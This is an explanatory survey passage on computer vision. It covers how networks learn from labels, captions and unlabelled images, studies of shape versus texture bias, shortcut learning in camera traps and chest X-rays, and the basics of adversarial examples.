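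Aly and colleagues ran a more realistic simulation, in which detectors gave graded scores, although they also assumed that errors were independent. With only about 100 concepts, the detectors needed a mean average precision of at least 60% before search reached 20%, which they considered enough for practical use. Snoek and Worring reported that the median system in the 2008 round of TRECVID, the field's annual comparison, scored 5% or lower on every task they reviewed. These results do not refute the figure of 5,000, since nobody had that many detectors to test. But the figure applied only to searching one narrow kind of television, and search is a much smaller goal than understanding.

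### ImageNet and features that a network builds itself

All these detectors used labels to learn which human-designed features to rely on. A convolutional network also learns the features themselves from labels. This takes a great many labeled images, which ImageNet supplied. It contains over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, which online workers sorted under nouns from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. From 2010, an annual competition used about 1.2 million of these images in 1,000 categories.

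The first layer of a convolutional network applies filters to the image, much like the Gabor filters described earlier, but their weights start out random. The network then sets every negative result to zero, and this small step matters a great deal. Without it, any number of layers would amount to a single weighted sum, which can't even detect an edge between two pixels. With it, two filters are enough:

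edge = max(0, left − right) + max(0, right − left)

This gives 0 when the two pixels are equal and 1 when exactly one is bright, so it computes exclusive-or, which the linear classifier could not.

The second layer applies its filters to the results of the first, so it can respond to combinations such as a vertical edge that meets a horizontal one. Each of its units also depends on a larger area of the picture. If each filter is three units wide, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 × 5 and one in the third on 7 × 7. Many networks also shrink the grid between layers, which makes this area grow faster. The last layer produces a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

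During training, the program compares these probabilities with the label by computing a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct category. The loss falls from 1.61 when p is 0.2 to 0.11 when p is 0.9. The program works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this with the next images. Filters for edges appear without being programmed in, because they help to reduce the loss. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) looked for the image patches that most strongly activated each layer of such a network and found the progression described earlier, from edges through textures and parts to whole objects.

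In 2012, the network AlexNet, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, won the competition by a wide margin. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct category wasn't among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's was 16.4%, while the best entry from another team, which used hand-designed features, had 26.2%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning errors over the years:

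| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The result persuaded most of the field to stop designing features. Learned features also turned out to be useful for other tasks. Barz and Denzler describe how, in 2014, two groups took networks trained on ImageNet and used the numbers from a late layer to search for images. This worked surprisingly well, although nobody had trained the networks for searching.

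In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), one trained annotator had an error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 images, and a second had 12.0% on a smaller set. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with an error rate of 4.94%, the first published result below the better annotator's. Newspapers soon reported that computers could see better than people, though the human figure came largely from one person. The 2015 paper also warned that its result didn't make machine vision better than human vision in general. Many of the human errors came from confusing similar categories, such as the 120 breeds of dog, or forgetting that a category existed.

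ImageNet accuracy is now mainly of historical interest. The competition's classification track ended in 2017, and researchers have since used the stricter top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess. Duan and Kuo list a method that reached 90.35% in 2020 with extra training data. For networks trained on ImageNet alone, *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0%, half a percentage point above the best earlier convolutional network in its comparison. There isn't much left to gain, partly because some of the labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated the share at about 6% in the standard test images.

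### Learning from captions

A label such as "bus" leaves out almost everything else in the picture, and a network trained on 1,000 categories can't name anything outside them. Captions have no fixed vocabulary, and the web has billions of them. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text and used them to train CLIP.

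During training, CLIP's image and text networks produce embeddings for a batch of N images and their N captions. The program calculates the cosine similarity s of every image with every caption. For image i, it turns the similarities into probabilities:

p(caption j for image i) = exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. The loss for the image is −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to its own caption. The program also calculates a loss for each caption across all the images, then averages the image and caption losses.

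Suppose a batch contains three captions, and a photograph of a bus has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.20 with one about a tram and 0.10 with one about a bowl of soup. At a temperature of 0.1, the row looks like this:

| Caption | Similarity | exp(s / 0.1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus (match) | 0.30 | 20.09 | 0.67 |
| Tram | 0.20 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| Soup | 0.10 | 2.72 | 0.09 |

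The loss is about 0.41. If training raises the similarity of the match to 0.40, its probability becomes 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17. Training also pushes the wrong captions away, each in proportion to its probability, so the tram caption gets a stronger push than the soup caption. CLIP therefore learns most from wrong captions that nearly match the image. These are common because the actual batches had 32,768 pairs. A caption written for one photograph of a beach may fit another just as well, but the loss still counts it as wrong.

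To classify a picture, a user writes a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a bus", and CLIP picks the one closest to the picture. CLIP reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.2 million labelled training images, about the same as a well-known network that had trained on them. The user can change the categories by typing new ones, whereas concept detectors needed another round of labelling for each new concept.

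Captions are an uneven source of meaning. Barz and Denzler explain that people rarely describe what is visible in a picture and tend to add information it doesn't show, such as who made it. Few people mention, for example, that a mug is to the left of a plate. If no caption in the batch depends on such a detail, minimizing the loss does little to train the network to record it.

### Joining a language model to an image encoder

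CLIP can choose among sentences but can't write one. A vision-language model can, because it passes the image network's output to a language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described a simple version called LLaVA in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP's image network divides a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 square patches and produces an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each.
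2. A connector, which is a single grid of learned weights, converts each embedding into a list of the length that the language model uses for a word.
3. The language model receives these 256 lists together with the user's question, and writes an answer one word at a time.

Training had two stages. In the first, Liu, Li and colleagues kept both large networks fixed and adjusted only the connector, using about 595,000 images with captions. In the second, they also adjusted the language model, using 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and explanations. The loss was again −ln p, this time for each correct next word. GPT-4 had generated the examples without access to the pictures, using captions and lists of object positions that people had provided, so the meaning still came indirectly from people.

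The connector has only a few million weights, compared with billions in the language model. That is enough because the image network and the language model have already learned most of what they need. The image network places pictures of buses near one another, and the language model was trained on a great deal of text about buses. It was also trained on text about the French Revolution, so it can supply facts about Charlotte Corday that no measurement of David's canvas would reveal. The data processing inequality implies, though, that it can't recover visual detail the image network has discarded. Some later models don't rely on a separately trained image network. Google, for example, said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini models on text and images together from the start.

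### Learning without labels or captions

Self-supervised training uses pictures alone, without reactions, labels or captions from people, so it tests whether meaning has to come from people. In DINO, by Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), two copies of a network receive different crops of the same photograph, with altered colours. Each copy sorts its crop into many unnamed categories. One copy, the student, learns to match the output of the other, the teacher. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

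The student and teacher networks could most easily agree by giving every image the same output. DINO prevents this by subtracting the teacher's average output from each of its outputs, so that no category always scores highest, and by concentrating each output on fewer categories. To match a crop of a dog's head with a crop of its back, the student then has to learn what the two have in common.

Caron, Touvron and colleagues tested the embeddings by giving each new ImageNet picture the label of its nearest neighbours. A small network got 78.3% right. Internally, the network also separated objects from their backgrounds quite cleanly, which the designers of early search systems had tried and failed to do with segmentation.

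The 2025 version, DINOv3, has about seven billion weights and was trained on 1.7 billion images. In long training runs, the embeddings of individual patches had tended to become less precise. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues countered this by keeping the similarities between patches close to those from earlier in the network's training. With a linear classifier on top, DINOv3 reaches 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the best networks trained on captions.

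So a program can learn to group pictures much as people do without being told how, which weakens Duan and Kuo's 2021 claim that the semantic gap closes mainly through labels. But the program doesn't learn what the groups are called, just as a rat can recognise an object without knowing its name. Both tests above needed ImageNet's labels to connect a group with the word "dog".

People also influence the training in less obvious ways. The designers decide that cropping and recolouring leave a picture's content unchanged, and the ugly duckling theorem implies that they have to make some choice of this kind. A network trained to ignore recolouring is less likely to learn the difference between a ripe tomato and a green one. Photographers choose their subjects and usually place them near the middle of the frame. For the second version, DINOv2, researchers selected web images that resembled those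 in existing collections, including ImageNet.

### The same object or the same kind of thing

Training that makes a program better at recognizing one kind of meaning can make it worse at recognizing another. Barz and Denzler found that as networks got better at finding particular buildings, they got slightly worse at searching general photographs. For the general test, they used 3,054 Flickr photographs, each with only one of 25 possible tags, and counted a result as correct if it had the same tag as the photograph used for the search.

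The way these networks were trained explains much of this. Many learned from sets of three photographs, two of one landmark and one of another, with a loss such as

loss = max(0, d(same) − d(different) + m)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero only when the photograph of the other landmark is further away by at least m. If both landmarks are Gothic churches, training pushes their embeddings apart, which suits a search for one particular church but not a search for Gothic churches in general.

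Results from 2025 show that the two abilities still differ, but that one network can have both. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues compared DINOv3 with two leading networks trained on captions, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder. The building test is a hard version of the Oxford collection that Barz and Denzler used, and its scores are mean average precision:

| Network | Learned from | ImageNet categories | Same Oxford building |
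|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 89.1% | 25.1% |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 89.3% | 32.7% |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 88.4% | 60.7% |

The three are almost equal at recognizing categories, but DINOv3 is far better at recognizing particular buildings. A likely reason is that captions often use "a church" without naming it, while two crops of one photograph always show the same church.

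Searching for images with words has also improved. One common test gives a program a caption and 5,000 photographs, and measures how often the program ranks the caption's original photograph first. CLIP scored 37.8% in 2021, and the Perception Encoder scored 58.1% in 2025. These scores probably understate how often the programs find a fitting photograph, because the test accepts only one even when others fit the caption equally well.

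Newer search systems build their embeddings with a whole vision-language model, so a query can combine a picture with an instruction. For example, someone who submits a photograph of a church can specify whether they want pictures of the same church or of other churches in the same style, which the program couldn't determine from the photograph alone. On MMEB-V2, a benchmark of 78 tasks involving images, videos and documents, the model released with the benchmark, VLM2Vec-V2, scored 58.0 out of 100 in July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding scored 77.8 in January 2026.

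## Do neural networks recognise objects by shape or by local detail?

Training rewards a network for giving the right label or matching the right caption, whatever evidence it uses. A network could learn to recognise elephants by their outline or by their wrinkled grey skin, since nearly every photograph of an elephant shows both. Testing it on more elephant photographs won't reveal which cue it relies on. Researchers have therefore made pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, or that leave one of them out.

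### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues ran the best-known of these tests in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,200 "cue-conflict" images. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes some of them, including a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with overlapping clock faces.

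The experiments compared 97 people with four convolutional networks (The Register, 2019). People and networks both recognised almost all the pictures that kept an object's own shape and texture, but they differed on the cue-conflict images. Shape bias is the share of answers that matched the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. It was about 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers. The other three networks ranged from 17% (VGG-16) to 43% (AlexNet).

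Geirhos and colleagues proposed the "texture hypothesis" that these networks depend more on an object's texture than on its overall shape. Part of their argument was that a network can do well on ImageNet without any information about overall shape. BagNet (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) does this by scoring each small patch of a picture for every category, then averaging the scores across patches. The positions of the patches make no difference, as in the bag of visual words.

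BagNets are networks that classify pictures using only small patches. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports that BagNets with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide classify 41%, 55% and 61% of ImageNet pictures correctly. A patch 33 pixels wide covers about 2% of a picture of the usual size. Local detail is therefore enough to classify many ImageNet pictures, though other networks may also use other information.

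The 2018 figures are now mainly of historical interest, because later networks have a much higher shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues themselves raised ResNet-50's by training it on repainted ImageNet pictures, in which texture no longer predicted the category. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) tested a Google network with 22 billion weights. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) used image generators as classifiers, by checking which category name best helped the generator to remove noise from a picture. One of these generators, Google's Imagen, had a higher shape bias than people:

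| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 22% |
| ResNet-50, repainted pictures | 81% |
| Google's 22-billion-weight network | 87% |
| People | 96% |
| Imagen, used as a classifier | 99% |

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues shifted the shape bias of vision-language models between 49% and 72% just by rewording the instructions. The measure therefore depends partly on how a model interprets the instructions, not only on what it can recognise.

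### What shape bias leaves out

Shape bias ignores every answer that matches neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose network A sees 100 cue-conflict images and judges 30 by shape, 50 by texture and 20 by neither. Its shape bias is 30/80, or 37.5%, although it recognised only 30% of the shapes. Network B is the same except that it has become much worse at recognising textures:

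| | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias | Shape accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 30 | 50 | 20 | 37.5% | 30% |
| Network B | 30 | 10 | 60 | 75% | 30% |

Network B's shape bias is twice as high, but it doesn't recognise a single extra shape.

Doshi and colleagues found a similar effect in 86 real networks. They removed the conflicting texture from the background of the cue-conflict images, leaving it only inside the object. Shape bias rose substantially across the networks, even though the shapes had not changed. Training on repainted pictures raises shape bias by about the same amount.

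People and networks can also have a similar shape bias but very different abilities to recognise shapes. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Cutler, Baumel and colleagues, 2026) tested both on images of computer-modelled objects, such as elephants and mugs, covered with the textures of other objects. The networks' answers matched the shape in 35% of cases and the texture in 27%. People named 87% of the shapes and 56% of the textures. The formula gives a shape bias of 56% for the networks and 61% for people, even though people recognised more than twice as many shapes. The comparison is approximate because people named shapes and textures in separate rounds, while each network gave one answer per image.

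The same experiment showed some objects with natural shading and shadows, and others as flat silhouettes filled with texture. Shading reduced the networks' texture bias, so part of the bias found in earlier tests may have come from flattening the objects. But shading helped people mostly with unusual views of an object, while it helped networks mostly with typical views. Cutler and colleagues argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern.

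### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge the original conclusion. They argue that testing a network with two conflicting cues shows which cue is more conspicuous, but not which one the network needs for ordinary photographs.

They also criticise how Geirhos and colleagues made the images and collected the answers. The "textures" contained colours and pieces of outline as well as surface patterns, so a network that seemed to rely on texture might have been relying on small shapes. The texture also covered the background, so it filled a larger area than the object. People answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

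Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and showed each one to people for 200 milliseconds. Twenty people took part, and they answered by clicking on words. To disrupt overall shape, the researchers cut the photograph into a grid of 3 by 3 pieces and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape too, they used a grid of 6 by 6. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by turning the picture grey. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs:

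| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the texture in the images was smoothed out, but only 28% when the images were cut into pieces small enough to split an ear or a wheel. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

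However, the two kinds of suppression differed in strength. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the 6 by 6 shuffle reduced edge structure to about 18% of its original level, while the smoothing filter left about half of the fine surface variation. Shuffling would therefore do more damage even to a network that relied on both cues equally. The choice of photographs may also have mattered, since a ResNet-50 had classified most of them with high confidence.

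The 3 by 3 shuffle is also a weak test of whether a viewer relies on overall shape. Each piece is about 75 pixels wide, which is enough for a dog's whole head, so a viewer can name the dog without knowing where its legs are. People lost only 3% of their accuracy on the shuffled images, even though they can use overall shape.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no filter can separate shape from texture completely, that shuffling pieces of an image adds artificial edges between them, and that some networks may have been trained on similarly altered images. They also note that their human experiment showed images only briefly and used few categories, so it may not represent everyday vision.

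The features a network relies on also depend on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 separately on medical and aerial images, and found that the medical networks depended more on colour and the aerial ones more on texture. Relying on texture makes sense for aerial images because texture often distinguishes a field from a housing estate.

Much of the dispute is about where local shape ends and texture begins. A wrinkle in elephant skin, for example, is part of the texture but also a short edge. Both sides agree that the older networks got most of their information from small areas. Neither experiment tests whether a network can use configural shape, the overall arrangement of an object's parts.

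### The same parts in a different arrangement

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognise objects by their shape. They showed VGG-19, an image-recognition network, silhouettes of 40 objects, each filled with another object's texture. The network ranked the shape's correct name first for only five objects, and 209th out of 1,000 possible names on average. Shape had more influence for man-made objects than for animals.

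Baker and colleagues took plain silhouettes that the network had classified correctly and rearranged their parts. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the network gave the same labels as before. They then kept the overall shape and altered small details along the contour. People had no difficulty with these silhouettes, but the network could no longer classify them. They concluded that networks use the relations between nearby edges but have no access to the shape of the whole object.

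*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same line of research, cites a finding that networks still classify about 40% of silhouettes correctly. A rabbit's silhouette has recognisable ears, for example, so a network can sometimes identify the animal without using the rest of the outline.

Baker and Elder (2022) used a milder change in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*. They cut animal silhouettes in half across the middle, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves, so that a bear might have its hind legs under its head. People recognised fewer of the altered animals, but the networks did as well as before. Making the networks' design or training more like the brain's did not change this. Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical shape has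 no effect, and that plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

In these tests, a network could succeed without using the arrangement. To prevent this, Doshi and colleagues made visual anagrams, which are sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. An image generator produced the pieces in steps. At each step, it calculated how to make the pieces look more like a wolf in the first order and more like an elephant in the second, then combined the two changes.

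Both pictures in a pair contain the same pieces, so counting local details can't distinguish them. A network's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it names both animals correctly. With nine possible animals, random guessing would succeed for one pair in 81, or about 1.2%. A network that always answered "wolf" would score zero, even though it would name every wolf correctly.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks on 72 pairs. The best came close to the human score, and the worst were near chance:

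| Network | Learned from | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images alone | 61.1% |
| SigLIP-B/16 | Captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP-G/14 | Captions | 77.8% |

BagNet's low score rules out the possibility that a network could identify the animals from the seams between the rearranged pieces alone. Rearranging the pieces creates new patterns at these seams, but BagNet scored poorly even though it could detect them.

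ImageNet accuracy doesn't reveal these differences. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP-B/16 classify 76% and 75% of ImageNet pictures correctly, yet SigLIP-B/16 solves more than three times as many anagrams. Shape bias doesn't reliably predict the configural shape score either. Training on repainted pictures greatly raised ResNet-50's shape bias, but such training had little or no effect on the score. Networks trained this way evidently learned to ignore texture without learning how an animal's parts fit together.

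The top four models in the ranking above are vision transformers. These networks divide a picture into patches and, in every layer, let each patch take in information from any other, however distant, a step called attention. To test whether attention between distant patches mattered, Doshi and colleagues limited attention in DINOv2 to patches at most two steps away. In the middle layers, this sharply reduced the configural shape score. When they allowed attention only to more distant patches, the score barely changed.

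They also compared embeddings within the networks. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces had similar embeddings. By the last layers, sharing pieces no longer mattered, and two wolves made of different pieces had more similar embeddings than the wolf and the elephant. In ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered most through the last layer. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) add in *When Models See Wholes* that the successful networks preserve information about position deep into their layers, and that information from distant patches changes how each patch is represented.

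The anagrams cover only nine kinds of animal, painted in black on grey. But the odd style doesn't explain the low scores, because networks that failed on the pairs could often name one of the two animals. The networks also ranked in nearly the same order on a larger set of 1,440 pairs. The test therefore shows that some networks can use the arrangement of parts when nothing else distinguishes two pictures, but not how often they do so in ordinary photographs, where an easier cue is usually available.

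### Broken outlines and silhouettes

Networks do worse when a picture has little local detail. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) compared 50 people with 1,038 networks on pictures of 12 kinds of everyday object, such as bananas and shovels. They replaced each object's outline with scattered fragments, which were either short lines that followed the outline's direction or dots, which have no direction. To recognise the object, a viewer has to join the fragments into an outline, which is called contour integration. The researchers started with very few fragments and added more until people could name the object.

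People identified objects from broken outlines with about 20% to 80% accuracy, depending on how broken the outline was. Most of the networks scored only slightly above chance (about 8% with 12 choices), and all of them did far worse than people. Both people and networks had been perfect on the original colour photographs. People and some networks did better with lines than with dots, so those networks make some use of an edge's direction. Larger models trained on more data do better on such pictures, and the vision-language model GPT-4o comes close to human accuracy.

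Doshi and coworkers (2025) found that standard convolutional networks trained on object recognition didn't group aligned edges into contours as people do, but learned to after further training on contour grouping.

Silhouettes pose a different problem because they keep the complete outline but nothing inside it. *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, published in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz in September 2026, describes a study in *iScience* by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their colleagues. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. Some pictures were solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept the details inside it but destroyed the large outline.

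None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all these conditions. When only the silhouette could identify the object, every network did worse than people. The anagram task is different, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the best anagram results. The pieces of an anagram contain brushstrokes and parts of animals, and a network has to combine them correctly, whereas a silhouette has such parts only along its edge. Südostschweiz doesn't mention whether the networks included vision-language models that answer in words, so the result can't be extended to them.

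A network may rely on local detail and still resemble the brain in some respects. Networks predict activity throughout the visual pathway well, and many researchers take this as evidence that networks recognise objects in the same way as people. The August 2026 preprint *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* instead attributes the match to the way both networks and brains represent texture. It notes that networks with better object recognition don't reliably predict brain activity better. Its explanation is plausible because the brain is known to summarise texture, particularly away from the centre of gaze. If it is right, a close match with brain activity wouldn't show whether a network uses an object's overall shape.

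### Architecture, data or training objective?

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that convolutional networks favour local patterns because their filters cover only small areas. Many of these networks also use pooling, which merges neighbouring values and loses their exact positions. Kayyam, who works at the chip company BrainChip, thinks more data will not correct this and that researchers need new designs that handle the relations between parts.

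His main evidence is a small experiment. He trained networks to tell striped squares from dotted circles in 28-by-28-pixel images. Either the shape or the pattern alone was enough to classify every training image correctly. When he then swapped the patterns, the networks classified the images by pattern instead of shape. He confined the pattern to the object, which avoids the problem with textured backgrounds in the original cue-conflict images.

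The experiment is weak evidence that convolution causes the preference for texture, because networks with other designs had the same preference. Kayyam also trained a vision transformer and a simple network without local filters, and both did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Stripes or dots filled the texture-only pictures, so these contained more of the relevant cue than the pictures with a single plain shape. The results suggest that repeated patterns are easy to learn, whatever the network's design.

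Changing how a network is trained can have a large effect even when its design stays the same. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that convolutional networks learned to classify conflicting images by shape at least as easily as by texture when the labels rewarded shape. They also found that networks mostly classified by shape after training on pictures that were cropped less severely and altered with blur, noise and colour changes. A severe crop may show only an elephant's flank, so training on many such crops favours learning skin texture. In Burgert and colleagues' test, a modern training method raised the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the 6 by 6 shuffle from 28% to 62%.

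The anagrams provide similar evidence about transformers. ViT-B/16, which learned from labels, scored 23.6%, while SigLIP-B/16, which has much the same design but learned from captions, scored 77.8%. A transformer's ability to connect distant parts of an image is therefore not enough if its training doesn't encourage it to use that ability.

Design does matter to some extent. BagNet can't learn how distant parts are arranged, however it is trained, because it never combines them before scoring. Smaller design differences matter too. Doshi and colleagues tested versions of the label-trained ViT-B/16 that recorded the positions of patches in different ways. The standard version, which gives each place in the picture its own code, had a configural shape score of 23.6%. A version that represented the distance and direction between patches scored 51.4%.

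Doshi and colleagues think the training objective is the main reason some networks do so well. DINOv2 is trained to match small crops to larger views of the same photograph, which rewards it for learning how a part relates to the whole. Training on captions may have a similar effect, since a caption usually describes the whole picture. Learning to fill in missing patches, another way of training without labels, was not enough by itself to produce high scores.

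That explanation fits the results, but the training data could also account for part of DINOv2 and SigLIP's advantage, because they trained on far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet's labelled photographs. The 86 networks also did not include a convolutional network trained in the same way as DINOv2 or SigLIP, so Kayyam could reply that the successful networks needed the transformer design as well as the right objective.

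Networks may also learn shape by seeing objects from several angles. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports tests of networks that had learned from several views of the same scene, together with information about the camera's movement. These were the first networks to match people's accuracy on the study's tests of three-dimensional shape. People get similar experience when they walk around a chair, but the result doesn't prove that they learn from it in the same way.

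To separate the explanations, researchers would have to train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same photographs, once with each objective, and then test every resulting model on the anagrams. If the convolutional network failed under every objective while the transformer succeeded, Kayyam's case would be much stronger. If both succeeded when trained with the DINOv2 objective and failed when trained with labels, the objective would be the better explanation.

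## Does a correct answer show that a model used the picture?

If every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass, a program that has learned only to detect grass will find all the cows. Grass is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training or test data without being what the question is about. To expose a shortcut, researchers have to find or make pictures in which the cue no longer predicts the right answer, as in the tests of shape and texture.

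### Animals in familiar places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, describe a commercial labelling service that recognised a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the service's top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

They measured the problem with camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. They used 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest. A network learned to recognise animals at ten of these places. They then tested it on pictures taken there on other days, and on pictures from nine new places with much the same mix of species. The table shows how often it gave the wrong label:

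| Test pictures | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping the images reduced errors everywhere, but they were still more than twice as common in new places. If the scenery had been the network's only problem, cropping should have removed most of that gap. However, a crop keeps a little of the background, and the cameras also differed in angle and lighting. The experiment therefore shows that recognition transferred poorly to new places, but the background may be only part of the reason.

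### Hospitals in chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a shortcut with more serious consequences. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH.

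Zech and colleagues used the AUC, the probability that a program ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. A program could score much higher by ignoring the lungs and ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. About 91.5% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and 79.9% of the other X-rays came from the NIH, so the program would rank 0.915 × 0.799, or 73%, of the pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, so they tie, and each tie counts as half. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking on their test images.

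A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. This drop is the clearest sign of the shortcut, because recognising the hospital doesn't help when every X-ray comes from the same hospital. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two.

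The pneumonia network scored 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays, but that figure is uncertain because only 39 of them showed pneumonia. Zech and colleagues also trained networks on sets of X-rays in which pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one. Networks trained on the unequal sets scored better on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but not on those from Indiana.

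### Backgrounds in recent tests

Later models were trained on far more varied pictures, in which a cow's surroundings are a less reliable clue to what it is. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that several large pretrained models did about as well on pictures of dogs in unexpected surroundings as methods designed for the task. It attributes this partly to the many dog photographs in the models' training data, so the result may not extend to less familiar subjects.

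Another test removes the object and keeps its surroundings. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA-1.6-7B, an older open model, still reported the missing object in 61.2% of pictures that showed only the background and in 64.8% of pictures where software had painted over the object. Further training reduced these errors to between 12% and 23%. Vision-language models can therefore still rely on the surroundings to report an object, although one older model is weak evidence about the best ones.

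### Signals that people can't see

Some useful cues are invisible to people. Researchers learned of them through adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's label.

A single weighted sum shows how this can happen. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each one by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results to get a score for "cat". If someone raises every number that has a positive weight by one brightness level out of 255 and lowers all the others by one, each change adds only 0.001 to the score, but together they add about 151. Ordinary camera noise of the same strength is harmless because its changes have random directions, so they mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.4.

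For very small changes to the picture, a neural network behaves roughly like a single weighted sum. An attacker can work out which way to change each pixel by using the same calculation that trains the network, but adjusting the picture instead of the weights.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this sensitivity arises because the network responds to patterns that really do predict the category in ordinary photographs, not because of a defect. They slightly altered each picture in a ten-category collection until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored it under that label. For example, a picture might still look like a cat to people but be labeled "deer" and contain faint patterns that the network associated with deer.

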